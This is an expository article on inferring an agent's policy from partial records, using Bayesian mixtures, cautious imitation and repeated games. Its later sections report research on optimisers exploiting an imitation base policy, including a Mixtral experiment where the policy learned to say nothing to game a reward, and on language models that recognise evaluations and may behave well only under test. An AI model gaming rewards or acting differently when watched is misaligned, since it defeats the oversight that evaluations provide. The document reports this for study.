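# Inferring an Agent's Policy from Partially Observed Actions and Observations

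## Policies, histories and what an observer sees

In artificial intelligence and economics, an agent is anything that takes in information from its surroundings and acts on them, such as a chess program, a driver or a foraging animal. Its policy is the rule that links what it takes in to what it does. Policy inference is the problem of recovering that rule from a usually incomplete record of the agent's behaviour. Albrecht and Stone (2017) call this problem policy reconstruction in their survey of the field, *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, and Šošić, Zoubir and Koeppl (2016) call it policy recognition in *A Bayesian Approach to Policy Recognition and State Representation Learning*.

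Several research communities have arrived at this problem separately. In imitation learning, a machine learns a task by copying a demonstrator's policy. In opponent modelling, a player tries to predict what another player will do. The oldest method there, "fictitious play", dates from 1951 and counts how often the opponent has made each move. Economists and behavioural scientists observe the choices people and animals make. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, lists workers choosing between job offers and physicians choosing treatments. In system identification, engineers build a model of a system from its observed behaviour. One use Šošić and colleagues consider is detecting a malfunctioning agent that has only partial control over its own actions.

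### Histories and policies

At each step, an agent receives an observation from its environment and then takes an action. The agent's history is the sequence of observations and actions so far, and a policy gives the probability of each action after each history. The dynamics are the probabilities with which the environment produces the next observation in response to each action. The observer is the person or program trying to work out the policy, and the record is the part of the exchange that the observer sees. A complete record contains every observation and action.

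Suppose a doorkeeper hears either a ring or nothing at each step, each with probability 1/2 and independently of all earlier events, and then opens the door or waits. The observer considers two policies. Under policy A, the doorkeeper opens with probability 0.9 after a ring and 0.1 after silence. Under policy B, the doorkeeper opens with probability 0.5 whether or not the bell rings. Under both policies, the doorkeeper opens the door half the time in the long run, so the policies differ only in how the openings correlate with the rings.

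A and B are very simple policies because each depends only on the latest observation. In general, a policy can depend on the entire history. Before the tenth action, the doorkeeper could have any of 524,288 histories (ten observations and nine actions, with two possibilities for each), and a policy may assign a different probability of opening to each one. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) lets both the demonstrator and the environment depend on the entire past, and assumes only that the demonstrator's policy belongs to some known countable list. Most other work restricts the candidate policies further, for instance to finite-state controllers, which have a fixed number of memory states.

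### Inferring a policy and inferring a reward

A policy describes what the agent does. A reward function, which scores each situation and action by how much the agent gains from it, is supposed to explain why. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the reward function from behaviour, and much of the literature on learning from demonstrations is about this. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a copied policy is tied to the dynamics it was copied under, whereas a reward can in principle carry over to new ones. If the doorkeeper moves to a building where callers knock, policy A makes no prediction because it has no entry for a knock, but knowing that the doorkeeper wants to let callers in still gives one.

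Behaviour constrains an agent's reward much less than it constrains its policy. In the standard setting that Villin and colleagues describe, many reward functions fit demonstrations from a single set of dynamics equally well. Demonstrations under two sufficiently different sets of dynamics can identify the reward, but only if the expert acts optimally apart from a known amount of randomness.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that condition, which makes the problem much worse. They split an agent into a reward function and a planner, which is the procedure, good or bad, that turns the reward into a policy. Even if the observer knows the policy and the environment perfectly, every reward function fits, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and returns that policy. Less trivially, a planner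 that maximises a reward and one that minimises its negative produce the same behaviour. A doorkeeper who opens the door after the bell rings may like callers, or may dislike them and be reliably bad at keeping them out. Watching the agent in more environments does not necessarily help, because the planner remains unknown in all of them.

A milder version of this problem occurs in applied work. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, warns that an apparent preference for staying at home may instead reflect childcare or a lack of usable transport. The prediction "this person will stay at home" can be accurate in either case, and policy inference requires only the prediction. Šošić and colleagues also defend this narrower task, arguing that someone who only wants to match an agent's behaviour locally does not always need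 to understand its intentions. Goals and beliefs can still be useful for specifying candidate policies compactly, which is how goal-based models use them.

### The probability of an exchange

Everything that follows rests on one piece of arithmetic. Suppose the exchange lasts n steps. Write oₜ for the observation at step t, aₜ for the action that comes after it, and hₜ for the history just before that action, so that hₜ ends with oₜ. The chance of the whole exchange is the chance of the first observation, times the chance of the first action given that observation, times the chance of the second observation given both, and so on to the end. Half of these terms belong to the environment and half to the agent. Sorted into two groups, they give

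P(exchange | π) = W × G(π)

W = E(o₁) × E(o₂ | h₁, a₁) × … × E(oₙ | hₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁)

G(π) = π(a₁ | h₁) × π(a₂ | h₂) × … × π(aₙ | hₙ)

Here π is the policy and E the dynamics. Shelton (2013), in *Policy Improvement for POMDPs using Normalized Importance Sampling*, calls the two factors the effect of the world and the effect of the agent. The useful fact is that W does not contain π. When an observer with a complete record asks how much more probable one policy makes it than another, W appears above and below the line and cancels:

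P(exchange | A) / P(exchange | B) = G(A) / G(B)

Suppose the doorkeeper hears a ring and opens, then hears nothing and waits. The environment factor is 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.25. The agent factor is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 under policy A and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 under policy B. The full probabilities are 0.2025 and 0.0625, and their ratio is 3.24. Now suppose the bell rings only one time in ten. The environment factor falls to 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 and the full probabilities to 0.0729 and 0.0225, but the ratio is still 3.24. An observer with a complete record can compare policies without knowing how often the bell rings.

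Shelton used this factorisation for a different purpose, to estimate how well an untried policy would perform from trials run under other policies. The method reweights each trial by the ratio of its probabilities under the new policy and the old. Shelton's learner could not compute either probability, because both depend on facts about the world that it never saw, but it could compute the ratio, because the terms that depend on those facts cancel. Murjani and Patel (2026), in *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, use the same factorisation to compare two candidate environments under one fixed policy, in which case the policy terms cancel instead.

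The cancellation holds only if the environment responds to what the agent does and not to the policy behind it. If callers knew in advance which doorkeeper was on duty and avoided the erratic one, the number of rings would itself be evidence about the policy, and W would no longer be the same on both sides. The order of events also matters, because each action may depend only on what the agent has already received. Murjani and Patel have the agent act first and observe afterwards, while the doorkeeper listens first. Either convention works if the terms are written in the matching order.

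Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, write the agent factor as the probability of the outputs given the inputs, which is convenient because the inputs then need no model. But this notation can mislead. G(π) multiplies the probability of each action given what came before it. This product can differ from the probability of the actions given the full list of observations, because a later observation can be evidence about an earlier action. If callers ring again whenever nobody opens, a second ring suggests that the doorkeeper waited the first time. In the doorkeeper example, the rings do not depend on whether the doorkeeper opens the door, so the two quantities are equal.

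### When the agent cannot see everything either

Most environments contain more than the agent can perceive. The standard model for this is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, introduce it with a robot finding its way around an office building. The robot has a map, but it sometimes overshoots a turn or mistakes a corridor for a corner. At any moment the world is in some state (here, the robot's true position) that the robot cannot observe directly. Its action changes the state with certain probabilities, and the new state produces an observation, again with certain probabilities. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and action. The usual definition adds a reward, which the agent tries to accumulate. Armstrong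 (2018), in *Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments*, leaves out the reward, which isn't needed to describe how the agent and environment interact.

A robot with no memory would react only to its latest observation, so it would do the same thing in every place that looked the same. The policy in a POMDP is therefore a function of the history, as in the definition above, and *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2026) still defines it this way. An agent that knows the dynamics can compress the history into a belief state, which assigns a probability to each possible state of the world.

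Kaelbling and colleagues give an example with four cells in a row. The agent can recognise the third cell, which is the goal, but the other three look identical. A move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.9 and in the opposite direction otherwise, and an agent that runs into the end of the row stays put. The agent starts by assigning equal probability to the three identical cells, then moves east and does not see the goal. It now assigns probability 0.10 to the first cell and 0.45 each to the second and fourth. After it moves east again and still does not see the goal, the probability of the fourth cell rises to 0.74.

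The probability of a history still factorises when world states are hidden. Armstrong computes it by summing over every sequence of states the world might have passed through. The agent chooses its actions using only its observations and past actions, so the policy terms are the same for every sequence and factor out of the sum. W still cancels, although it is now a sum that may be infeasible to compute.

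### What may be missing from the record

In a POMDP, the agent only partially observes the state of the world. An observer of that agent may know more than the agent in one respect and less in another. Panella (2013), in *Multiagent Stochastic Planning With Bayesian Policy Recognition*, studies an observer who sees the true state and every action the agent takes, but neither the agent's observations nor its memory. Albrecht and Stone trace a similar progression through the games researchers have used. In chess everyone sees everything, in poker the opponent acts on cards nobody else can see, and in robot soccer a player may have to infer a pass from the ball's movement.

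Three things can be hidden from the observer, and each damages the product W × G(π) in its own way.

When the agent's actions are hidden, the observer cannot evaluate the policy terms directly, because they are probabilities of those actions. Someone in the hall who hears the bell but cannot see the door has this problem. The observer has to sum over every action the agent might have taken, and the environment term can differ for each one because the dynamics respond to actions. W is then no longer a common factor, so the inference depends on the dynamics. Šošić and colleagues work with such records and assume known dynamics, since with unrestricted dynamics any observed change could be attributed to the environment. *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* (2026) proves a related result, that observations from a single demonstrator do not in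 general separate the policy from the dynamics.

Hidden memory does not change W. Suppose the doorkeeper keeps a private tally of rings and opens only on every second one. An observer who hears every ring and sees every opening has a complete record of both, but the record doesn't include the tally on which each action depends. In this case, Shelton sums over all the sequences of memory states the agent might have gone through. The whole sum is inside the agent factor, so the environment still cancels, but the observer can no longer compute G(π) by reading off each term and multiplying.

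When the agent's inputs are hidden, the observer knows the action in each policy term but not the history it responds to. For example, someone across the street might see the door open and close but be too far away to hear the bell. The observer must then average over the inputs the agent might have received, with weights that come from the environment's dynamics. So in this case too, the observer has to include the environment terms, which could be ignored when the record was complete.

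## Computing a posterior over policies from a complete record

The ratio G(A) / G(B) measures how strongly a complete record favours one policy over another. To turn such ratios into probabilities, the observer needs a prior, which is the weight w(π) that each candidate policy has before the observer looks at the record. Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the policy's likelihood and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

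w(π | record) = w(π) × G(π) / Σ w(π′) × G(π′)

The sum runs over every candidate π′, and the environment factor W cancels as before.

Suppose the doorkeeper opens after each of five rings and waits after each of five silences. Policy A gives these ten actions probability 0.9¹⁰, about 0.35, and policy B gives them 0.5¹⁰, about 0.001. The record favours A by about 357 to 1. An observer who began with even odds now gives A probability 0.997. One who began by giving A probability 0.01 now gives it 0.78, so ten steps can overturn a fairly strong prior, though the prior still affects the result. If the doorkeeper had opened after one of the silences, the ratio would be nine times smaller, about 40 to 1.

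### Predicting the next action

An observer often wants a forecast more than a verdict on which policy is right. The Bayesian forecast is the average of the candidates' forecasts, weighted by their posterior probabilities:

ξ(a | h) = Σ w(π | h) × π(a | h)

This average is the Bayes mixture. After the ten steps above, an observer who started with even odds assigns probability 0.899 to the doorkeeper opening at the next ring. This is slightly below A's 0.9 because B still has a little weight.

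The mixture comes with a guarantee that takes only a few lines to prove. Multiply together the probabilities that the mixture gave, step by step, to the actions the agent actually took. The rescalings cancel from one step to the next, and the product is Σ w(π) × G(π). If the true policy is among the candidates, this sum contains its term, so the product is at least w(true) × G(true). In logarithms:

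log G(true) − log(product) ≤ log(1 / w(true))

The left side is the mixture's total prediction error relative to an observer who knew the policy from the start. The right side does not grow with the length of the record. With even odds on A and B, the bound is log₂ 2, or one bit. If A is the true policy, the first forecast (0.7 where A gives 0.9) adds 0.36 bits of error, the second adds 0.25, and all ten total 0.996. In natural logarithms, the same bound also limits the expected sum of the squared differences between the mixture's probabilities and the true ones, so large errors must eventually become rare on the histories that the agent actually produces. This guarantee does not apply to histories that never occur, which the next section discusses.

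Averaging over policies matters because, as Cohen and colleagues note, error bounds for an observer who relies only on the most probable policy tend to scale with 1 / w(true) rather than with its logarithm. If the true policy has a prior weight of one in a million, 1 / w(true) is a million and its natural logarithm is about 14.

### Choosing the prior

The simplest prior suits a policy that depends only on which of a few states the agent is in. The observer keeps a table with a row for each state and a column for each action, and every cell starts with a small pretend count, often one. Each time the agent acts, the observer adds one to the matching cell. The forecast probability of an action in a given state is its count divided by the row's total. This amounts to putting a Dirichlet prior on each row's action probabilities, or a Beta prior if there are only two actions. With two actions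 and starting counts of one, an agent that has opened after all five rings so far is forecast to open after the next with probability 6/7, about 0.86.

This observer is less confident than the one who compared only A and B, because it must estimate the probability of opening from scratch. The prior gives no weight to any single value of that probability, so the total error no longer has a fixed upper bound. With two actions and starting counts of one, the error for a row visited n times can reach log(n + 1), which still grows very slowly.

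The main weakness of a table is that we can't use evidence about one row to learn about any other. This is harmless with two rows, but the doorkeeper could have any of 524,288 histories before the tenth action. If the table had a row for each, almost all the rows would have no evidence.

A prior over programs avoids this problem because a short program can cover many histories with one rule. One option Cohen and colleagues give is to weight every program that computes a policy in linear time in proportion to 2^(−length), with length in bits. "Open after a ring" then gets a much higher prior weight than a long list of special cases. The upper bound on error is then roughly the length of the shortest program for the true policy, so if an agent takes 1,000 bits to describe, the mixture's error is at most about 1,000 bits, however long the record. But program lengths depend on the programming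 language, and Cohen and colleagues see no clear grounds for choosing one language over another.

Searching through programs is also slow. Silver, Allen and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Bayesian Imitation Learning with Logical Program Policies*, made the search manageable for a family of grid puzzles in which each action is a click on one cell. Their policies have two layers. The bottom layer consists of small programs that each check a single fact, such as whether the cell to the right of the click is empty. The top layer is a logical formula that combines these facts with "and", "or" and "not" to decide which clicks are allowed. The policy picks uniformly at random among the allowed clicks. A formula that forbids a move the demonstrator made has likelihood zero, and one that allows the move as one of k cells gives it probability 1/k, so the likelihood is highest for formulas that allow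 the demonstrated moves and few others. The prior favours formulas built from fewer and simpler programs.

The learner lists small programs from simplest to most complex and combines them with a standard decision-tree method, rather than searching over whole policies. It approximates the full posterior with the 25 best policies it has found, weighted by their posterior probabilities. On six games, including the matchstick game Nim and a chess checkmate, five or fewer demonstrations could be enough for perfect play on new boards. Convolutional neural networks needed 20 to 1,000 times as much data. For Nim, the method found a winning policy after trying fewer than 100 small programs, in about a second on a laptop. A search over whole policies had more than 13 billion candidates to consider and had not found a winning policy after six hours.

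Silver and colleagues also reran the learner with a uniform prior. Its success rate fell from 100% to 44% on the checkmate game and to 78% on a chasing game, but stayed at 100% on the other four. When they kept the small programs but replaced the logical formula with a neural network, the success rate fell to zero on two games. In these experiments, the restriction to logical formulas contributed more to the learner's success than the prior's weighting of those formulas.

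### An imitator that asks when the candidates disagree

An imitator has to act on what it infers, and a mixture that still gives B some weight will sometimes do what only B would do. Most earlier theory made such mistakes cheap by assuming that the environment restarts, as if a driver received a new car after every crash. Cohen and colleagues dropped that assumption and designed a more cautious learner. At each step, either the imitator picks the action or it asks the demonstrator to pick. It works as follows:

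1. The imitator computes a posterior using only the actions that the demonstrator picked. It leaves out its own actions, which carry no evidence about the demonstrator. (A later section describes what happens to a learner that counts them.)
2. It ranks the candidates by posterior weight and keeps a top set. A candidate belongs to this set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it, where α is a small number that the designer chooses.
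3. For each action, it takes the lowest probability that any policy in the top set gives to that action.
4. It picks an action with these lowest probabilities. They add up to less than one whenever the top policies disagree, and with the leftover probability, θ, it queries the demonstrator.

In the earlier doorkeeper example, suppose A and B start with even odds and α = 0.01. After a ring, A opens with probability 0.9 and waits with probability 0.1, while B does each with probability 0.5. The imitator takes each action with the lower of the two policies' probabilities, so it opens with probability 0.5, waits with probability 0.1, and asks with the remaining 0.4. Each time the demonstrator does what A makes likely, the odds on A grow by a factor of 1.8. After eight such actions, B's posterior weight is 0.009, which is less than α. B then leaves the top set, so the imitator acts exactly as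 A would and stops asking.

Three theorems describe the general case. In them, w is the prior weight of the demonstrator's true policy πᵈ, k is the number of possible actions, and πⁱ(a | h) is the probability that the imitator itself picks action a.

Theorem 1 limits the queries:

E[Σₜ θₜ³] ≤ k α⁻³ (24/w + 12)

Because the sum over infinite time is finite, the probability of a query must tend to zero, although the imitator may never stop querying.

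Theorem 2 concerns the top set:

P(πᵈ is in the top set at every step) ≥ 1 − α/w

In the doorkeeper example, the chance that the true policy ever drops out is at most 0.01/0.5, or 2%.

Theorem 3 assumes that the true policy never drops out and that α is less than w. The imitator's own action probabilities then converge to the demonstrator's:

E[Σₜ (Σₐ |πⁱ(a | hₜ) − πᵈ(a | hₜ)|)³] ≤ k α⁻³ (24/w + 12) / (1 − α/w)

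An imitator that always asked would reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour perfectly, so Theorem 1 matters because it limits how often the imitator asks. Theorem 2 needs α to be well below w, but the other two bounds grow with the cube of 1/α, so a smaller α weakens them. In effect, they grow with the fourth power of 1/w, and Cohen and colleagues do not know whether this can be improved.

Their toy example shows how loose the bounds are. A travel agent chooses restaurants for three fussy clients by deciding on four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. For each client and feature, the agent says yes with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which makes 3¹² = 531,441 candidate policies. A client quits after seeing strong evidence that the recommendations reflect someone else's tastes. With α = 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator made 486.75 ± 52.63 queries in 2¹⁵ (32,768) steps, over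 20 random seeds, and no client quit. Only about three in eight steps include a request for a restaurant, so the imitator asked for help with roughly 4% of requests.

At step 1,000 of one run, the policies in the top set assigned probabilities from 0.11 to 0.44 to one combination of features. The imitator used 0.11, half the leading candidate's probability. If all the candidates start with equal weight, the upper bound in Theorem 1 for this example is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The sum it bounds cannot exceed the number of steps, 32,768, so the theorem guarantees nothing over a run of this length, and the low number of queries is an experimental result.

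### Why a plain mixture is a weak restraint

A model of a trusted policy can also be used to restrain another system. Developers who train a language model to maximise a reward commonly penalise it for straying from a base policy that only predicts human text. The usual measure of straying is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is how much evidence, on average, the trained model's actions give an onlooker that they came from that model and not from the base policy. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens if the base policy is a Bayes mixture that imitates a trusted demonstrator.

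The mixture's error bound is little help here because it limits how badly the mixture predicts the demonstrator, whereas the restraint depends on how badly the mixture predicts the optimiser. Suppose the demonstrator never takes a certain action and the mixture gives it probability 0.001. This barely worsens the mixture's predictions of the demonstrator, but an optimiser can take the action every time that choice comes up with a KL divergence from the mixture of only ln 1,000, about 6.9 nats (the unit of KL divergence in natural logarithms).

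The 2024 paper proves that such openings always exist for a mixture over all computable policies with the program-length prior. For any candidate policy and any simple event that has not yet happened, another program copies the candidate until the event happens and then switches to maximising the reward. The switch adds only a few bits, Δ, to the program's length, so the altered program has at least 2^(−Δ) of the original's prior weight. The two make identical predictions before the event, so no amount of data from that period can separate them. When the event happens, the mixture still gives the reward-maximising behaviour a weight of at least 2^(−Δ), and an optimiser can adopt it with about Δ bits of divergence. More training data helps only by including more of the simple events, and the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function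 that tends to infinity.

The cautious imitator closes this gap. As long as the demonstrator's policy is in the top set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. Lowering the base policy's probabilities increases the divergence from it, so any optimiser that stays within a given divergence limit of the imitator is also within that limit of the demonstrator. If the demonstrator would never take an action, the imitator gives it probability zero, and an optimiser within any finite limit cannot take it either. The drawback is that the optimiser must sometimes ask for help instead of acting.

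In an experiment with the language model Mixtral-8x7B, the optimiser played a teacher talking to a student, whose lines came from the base model. The teacher was rewarded for student replies that an automatic classifier rated as positive, and a budget limited how far it could diverge from the base model. With a budget of 20 nats for the whole conversation, the teacher learned to say nothing, because the student then said nothing either and an empty reply reliably scored 0.5. The first few silences used most of the budget, and later ones used little. With 10 nats, the teacher stayed silent only part of the time. Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, judged the unoptimised teacher better in 85% of comparisons with the 10-nat version and 89% with the 20-nat version.

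This supports the idea that an optimiser can, with little penalty, push an imitator into a simple pattern that a demonstrator would hardly ever follow. It doesn't test the whole theorem, since Mixtral is not an explicit Bayesian mixture and the simplicity of silence doesn't come from its high reward. The experiment also didn't test the cautious imitator, for which the paper offers no practical approximation.

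### When the true policy is not among the candidates

All these guarantees assume realisability, meaning that the true policy is one of the candidates. Cohen and colleagues count this assumption among the main weaknesses of their results, because any computational model of a real demonstrator will differ from the demonstrator somewhere.

The posterior can be badly wrong if the true policy is not among the candidates. Suppose that the doorkeeper opens with probability 0.7 after a ring and 0.3 after silence, but the observer considers only A and B. In a typical 100 steps, the doorkeeper takes the action that A makes more likely 70 times and the other action 30 times. A's likelihood is 0.9⁷⁰ × 0.1³⁰ and B's is 0.5¹⁰⁰, so the record favours B by about 1,260 to 1. The 30 exceptions outweigh the 70 matches because A gives each exception a probability of only 0.1. The observer becomes almost certain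 that the doorkeeper ignores the bell, which is false.

The cautious imitator offers no protection in this case. Once A falls out of the top set, no disagreement remains, so the imitator stops asking and opens the door half the time regardless of the bell. Its queries depend on disagreement among the candidates, which can all agree and still be wrong. Cohen and colleagues think it plausible, but do not prove, that if the best available approximation to the demonstrator rarely causes some bad event, the imitator will rarely cause it either.

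The natural remedy is to widen the set of candidate policies. A table with adjustable probabilities would easily learn the 0.7 and 0.3 in this example, and a prior over programs covers far more policies. A harder problem arises when the agent is also an observer and chooses its actions by inferring the policies of others.

### Players who infer each other's strategies

Game theorists have studied this problem in repeated games, where policies are called strategies. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, considered players who repeat the same game forever. Each player knows its own payoffs, has a prior over the others' strategies, updates it by Bayes' rule and plays a best response to its beliefs. If those beliefs are compatible with the strategies the others actually use, every player eventually predicts future play accurately. Since each is also responding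 optimally, play comes to resemble an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain much by changing only its own strategy. Levy (2015), in *Limits to Rational Learning*, showed that play may still stay far from every exact equilibrium.

A player's prior satisfies the compatibility condition if it gives positive weight to the other players' true strategies. Kalai and Lehrer call this a grain of truth. The condition is realisability applied to games, but the true strategies are themselves best responses to beliefs, so a suitable set of candidate strategies must contain the best responses to priors over that same set.

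Some small sets of strategies contain their own best responses. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect, and defecting always gives a higher payoff within a round. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of strategies for this game. Each strategy cooperates until a certain round, or until either player defects, and then defects forever. A player who expects the opponent to use one of these strategies does best with another of them.

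*Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1997) argues that larger sets cause a problem. In many games, if the players optimise and their beliefs are suitably diverse, each will choose a strategy that the other was certain it would not use. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003) gives a simple case. Each of two players is sure that the other picks heads with some fixed probability, independently in every round, but does not know the probability. With a Beta prior, each player's best response is fictitious play, which bases each move on a count of the opponent's past moves. A player who does this is not picking heads with a fixed probability, so each player is certain of something false about the other and believes itself to be the more sophisticated of the two.

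By Nachbar's general theorem, no beliefs can meet three conditions at once in a large class of games. The first is that the players can learn to predict any strategies in their candidate sets. The second is that each set contains a best response to the other player's beliefs. The third is that the sets are diverse, which roughly means that a set containing one strategy also contains simple variations on it.

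The proof uses what Nachbar calls an "evil twin". In matching pennies, two players each show a side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. For any deterministic strategy the matching player might use, diversity ensures that the opponent's set includes a twin that always shows the opposite side. A matching player who learned to predict this twin would want to change strategy, so the original strategy was not a best response to beliefs that allowed for the twin. This is true of every strategy in the matching player's set, so that set contains no best response.

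Nachbar traces the idea to Philip Dawid's 1985 observation that a Bayesian's mixture is typically more complicated than any of the candidates it averages. This is harmless when the observer only watches the doorkeeper, because the observer's forecasting rule need not be a candidate for the doorkeeper's policy. The conflict appears when the doorkeeper also forecasts the observer and acts on that forecast.

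Foster and Young (2001), in *Impossibility of Predicting*, reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. They showed that in some very simple games where players are unsure of each other's payoffs, rational players almost never learn to predict each other even approximately. In matching pennies, a rational player randomises only if heads and tails look exactly equally good. When small random amounts drawn from a continuous range are added to the payoffs, exact ties have probability zero, so nobody randomises. But a player who doesn't randomise will lose every round once the opponent has learned to predict it.

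Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, replies that Nachbar's condition on learning is too strong, because players need only learn to predict opponents who are themselves optimising. In many coordination games, where both players gain by making compatible choices, the evil twin hurts itself as well as its victim, so a player can reasonably give it no weight. Bayesian learning then works in many of the games that Nachbar's theorem seemed to rule out. Matching pennies remains a problem because the twin benefits from its behaviour in that game.

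Another reply is to build a large set of strategies that contains its own best responses. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) presented the first formal solution of this kind, and Wyeth and colleagues corrected it and extended it to Kalai and Lehrer's Bayesian players. The set contains every computable strategy, together with best responses to beliefs over the set. The main obstacle is circularity, because a program that predicts its opponent by simulating it may have to simulate a simulation of itself, without end. The solution gives every program access to a "reflective oracle", a device that answers questions about how likely a program is to produce a given output, even if that program also consults the oracle.

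The oracle avoids contradiction by answering at random when the two probabilities are exactly equal. Otherwise, a program could query the oracle about which of two outputs the program is more likely to produce, then produce the other one. If the oracle answers this query with a fair coin flip, the program produces each output half the time, and neither answer is wrong.

This randomness also lets the construction avoid the impossibility results. Nachbar's theorem, as Wyeth and colleagues state it, requires every randomised strategy in the set to have a deterministic counterpart in the set that takes only actions the randomised strategy takes with at least some minimum probability, but the oracle-based set contains randomised strategies with no such counterpart. Foster and Young's argument fails because the set is countable, which rules out arbitrary real-valued shifts in the payoffs, and because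 the oracle can make the two sides of the coin look exactly equal in value.

Some reflective oracles are "limit-computable", meaning that a program can approximate them ever more closely but can never compute how close its approximation is. The construction also requires all players to use the same oracle, an assumption that Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify for real players. They speculate that it might suit members of a common culture.

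## What a complete record leaves undetermined

The mixture's error bound covers only the histories that the agent produces. Suppose the observer adds a policy C, which matches A except that the doorkeeper always waits after two rings in a row. If the record contains no consecutive rings, A and C give every recorded action the same probability, so the record doesn't change the odds between them.

Suppose that A, B and C start with equal weight, and that the ten steps in the earlier example alternate between rings and silences. B's weight falls to about 0.001, and A and C share the rest equally. The observer then gives a probability of 0.45 that the doorkeeper would open after a double ring, halfway between A's 0.9 and C's zero. A million more steps without a double ring would leave this forecast almost unchanged. If a double ring did occur, opening would rule out C, while waiting would shift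 the odds to 10 to 1 in C's favour, because A gives waiting a probability of only 0.1.

### Histories that never occur

The agent factor G(π) contains one term for each history in the record and none for any other history. So if two policies π and π′ agree at every history in the record, then

w(π | record) / w(π′ | record) = w(π) / w(π′)

A record of any length constrains a policy only at the histories it contains. Anything the observer concludes about other histories comes from how the prior links behaviour in one situation to behaviour in another.

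The environment strongly affects what a record leaves undetermined, even though its factor W cancels when the observer compares policies. If the bell rings half the time, the chance that ten steps contain no consecutive rings is 14%. If it rings one time in ten, the chance is 92%. If the bell needs a step to recharge, it can never ring twice in a row, so A and C are observationally equivalent in that building, meaning that no record from it can distinguish them. They would still behave differently in a building where the bell can ring on consecutive steps.

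The agent's policy also limits which histories can occur. A doorkeeper who never randomises always responds to the same ten observations with the same actions. Of the 524,288 possible histories before the tenth action, such a doorkeeper can reach only 1,024, one for each sequence of observations. The policy's entries for the other histories have no effect unless someone forces an action that the doorkeeper would not have chosen.

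The problem is more severe than the example suggests. A history includes everything that has happened so far, so it grows at every step and can occur only once in a run. In ten steps, the doorkeeper faces only ten of the 699,050 histories it could have faced. The observer can learn from the record only by assuming that some histories are alike. A table with one row for rings and one for silences treats all histories that end in a ring as the same situation. This makes learning fast but excludes C from the candidates, so the observer would confidently forecast an opening after a double ring without ever having seen a double ring.

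A prior over programs still includes C but gives it less weight than A. If the exception adds ten bits to the program, C starts at odds of 1 to 1,024 against A, and the odds stay there until a double ring occurs. Whether those odds are sensible depends on how often real doorkeepers have such exceptions, which an observer can't learn from this doorkeeper's record. The programs described in the previous section, which imitate a demonstrator until some new event and then pursue a reward, can't be ruled out for the same reason: the record doesn't contain the event that would distinguish them. An observer who can ring the bell can create the missing history, as a later section explains.

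### Beliefs that play never tests

Players in a game often learn about each other only from what happens as they play. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) defines a weaker condition than Nash equilibrium. Each player's strategy must be a best response to its beliefs about the others, and those beliefs must be correct on the path of play, meaning the histories that the players' strategies produce. Beliefs about other histories can be wrong, because players never see anything that contradicts them.

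For example, suppose two partners own a shop. Sharing it is worth 1 to each. Either can call in an arbitrator, who will give the whole shop to one partner without knowing which one called. Winning is worth 3 and losing is worth nothing. Each partner is sure the arbitrator would choose the other, so neither calls. They cannot both be right, but the arbitrator never acts, so they can go on like this for decades.

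This is not a Nash equilibrium. Whatever the arbitrator's real policy is, at least one partner would win with probability 1/2 or more. Calling is worth at least 1.5 to that partner, compared with 1 for sharing, so that partner would call if they knew the policy. Both partners have a complete record of the arbitrator's actions, but the record is empty because their beliefs keep them from calling, and only a call could correct those beliefs. The person watching the doorkeeper lacked evidence because of bad luck with the bell, not because of anything they believed.

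Knowing what the arbitrator wants could help. *Payoff Information and Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine, 1999) develops a stricter version of self-confirming equilibrium in which players use information about each other's payoffs. If both partners know that the arbitrator gains by choosing the older one, both should expect that choice, and the older partner will call.

False beliefs about unvisited histories also matter in economic policy. Robert Lucas argued that a statistical pattern observed under one government policy may break down under another because people adapt to the change. In *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, Fudenberg and Levine (2009) attribute both this problem and self-confirming equilibrium to false beliefs about play off the path. They note that the effects differ, because a government that changes policy based on a false belief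 creates new evidence that can expose the mistake. In the shop, the false beliefs discourage the only action that would expose them.

### Tests that an agent can recognise

Safety tests of language models have a similar gap. If a model can tell tests from ordinary use, the test record contains only histories that look like tests to the model. A policy of behaving well everywhere then has the same likelihood as one of behaving well only in recognisable tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) summarises tests by the evaluation group Apollo Research in which the model's written reasoning showed awareness of the evaluation in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Because of this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. OpenAI's next card, from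 November 2026, reports more signs of such awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra, according to the highlights in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

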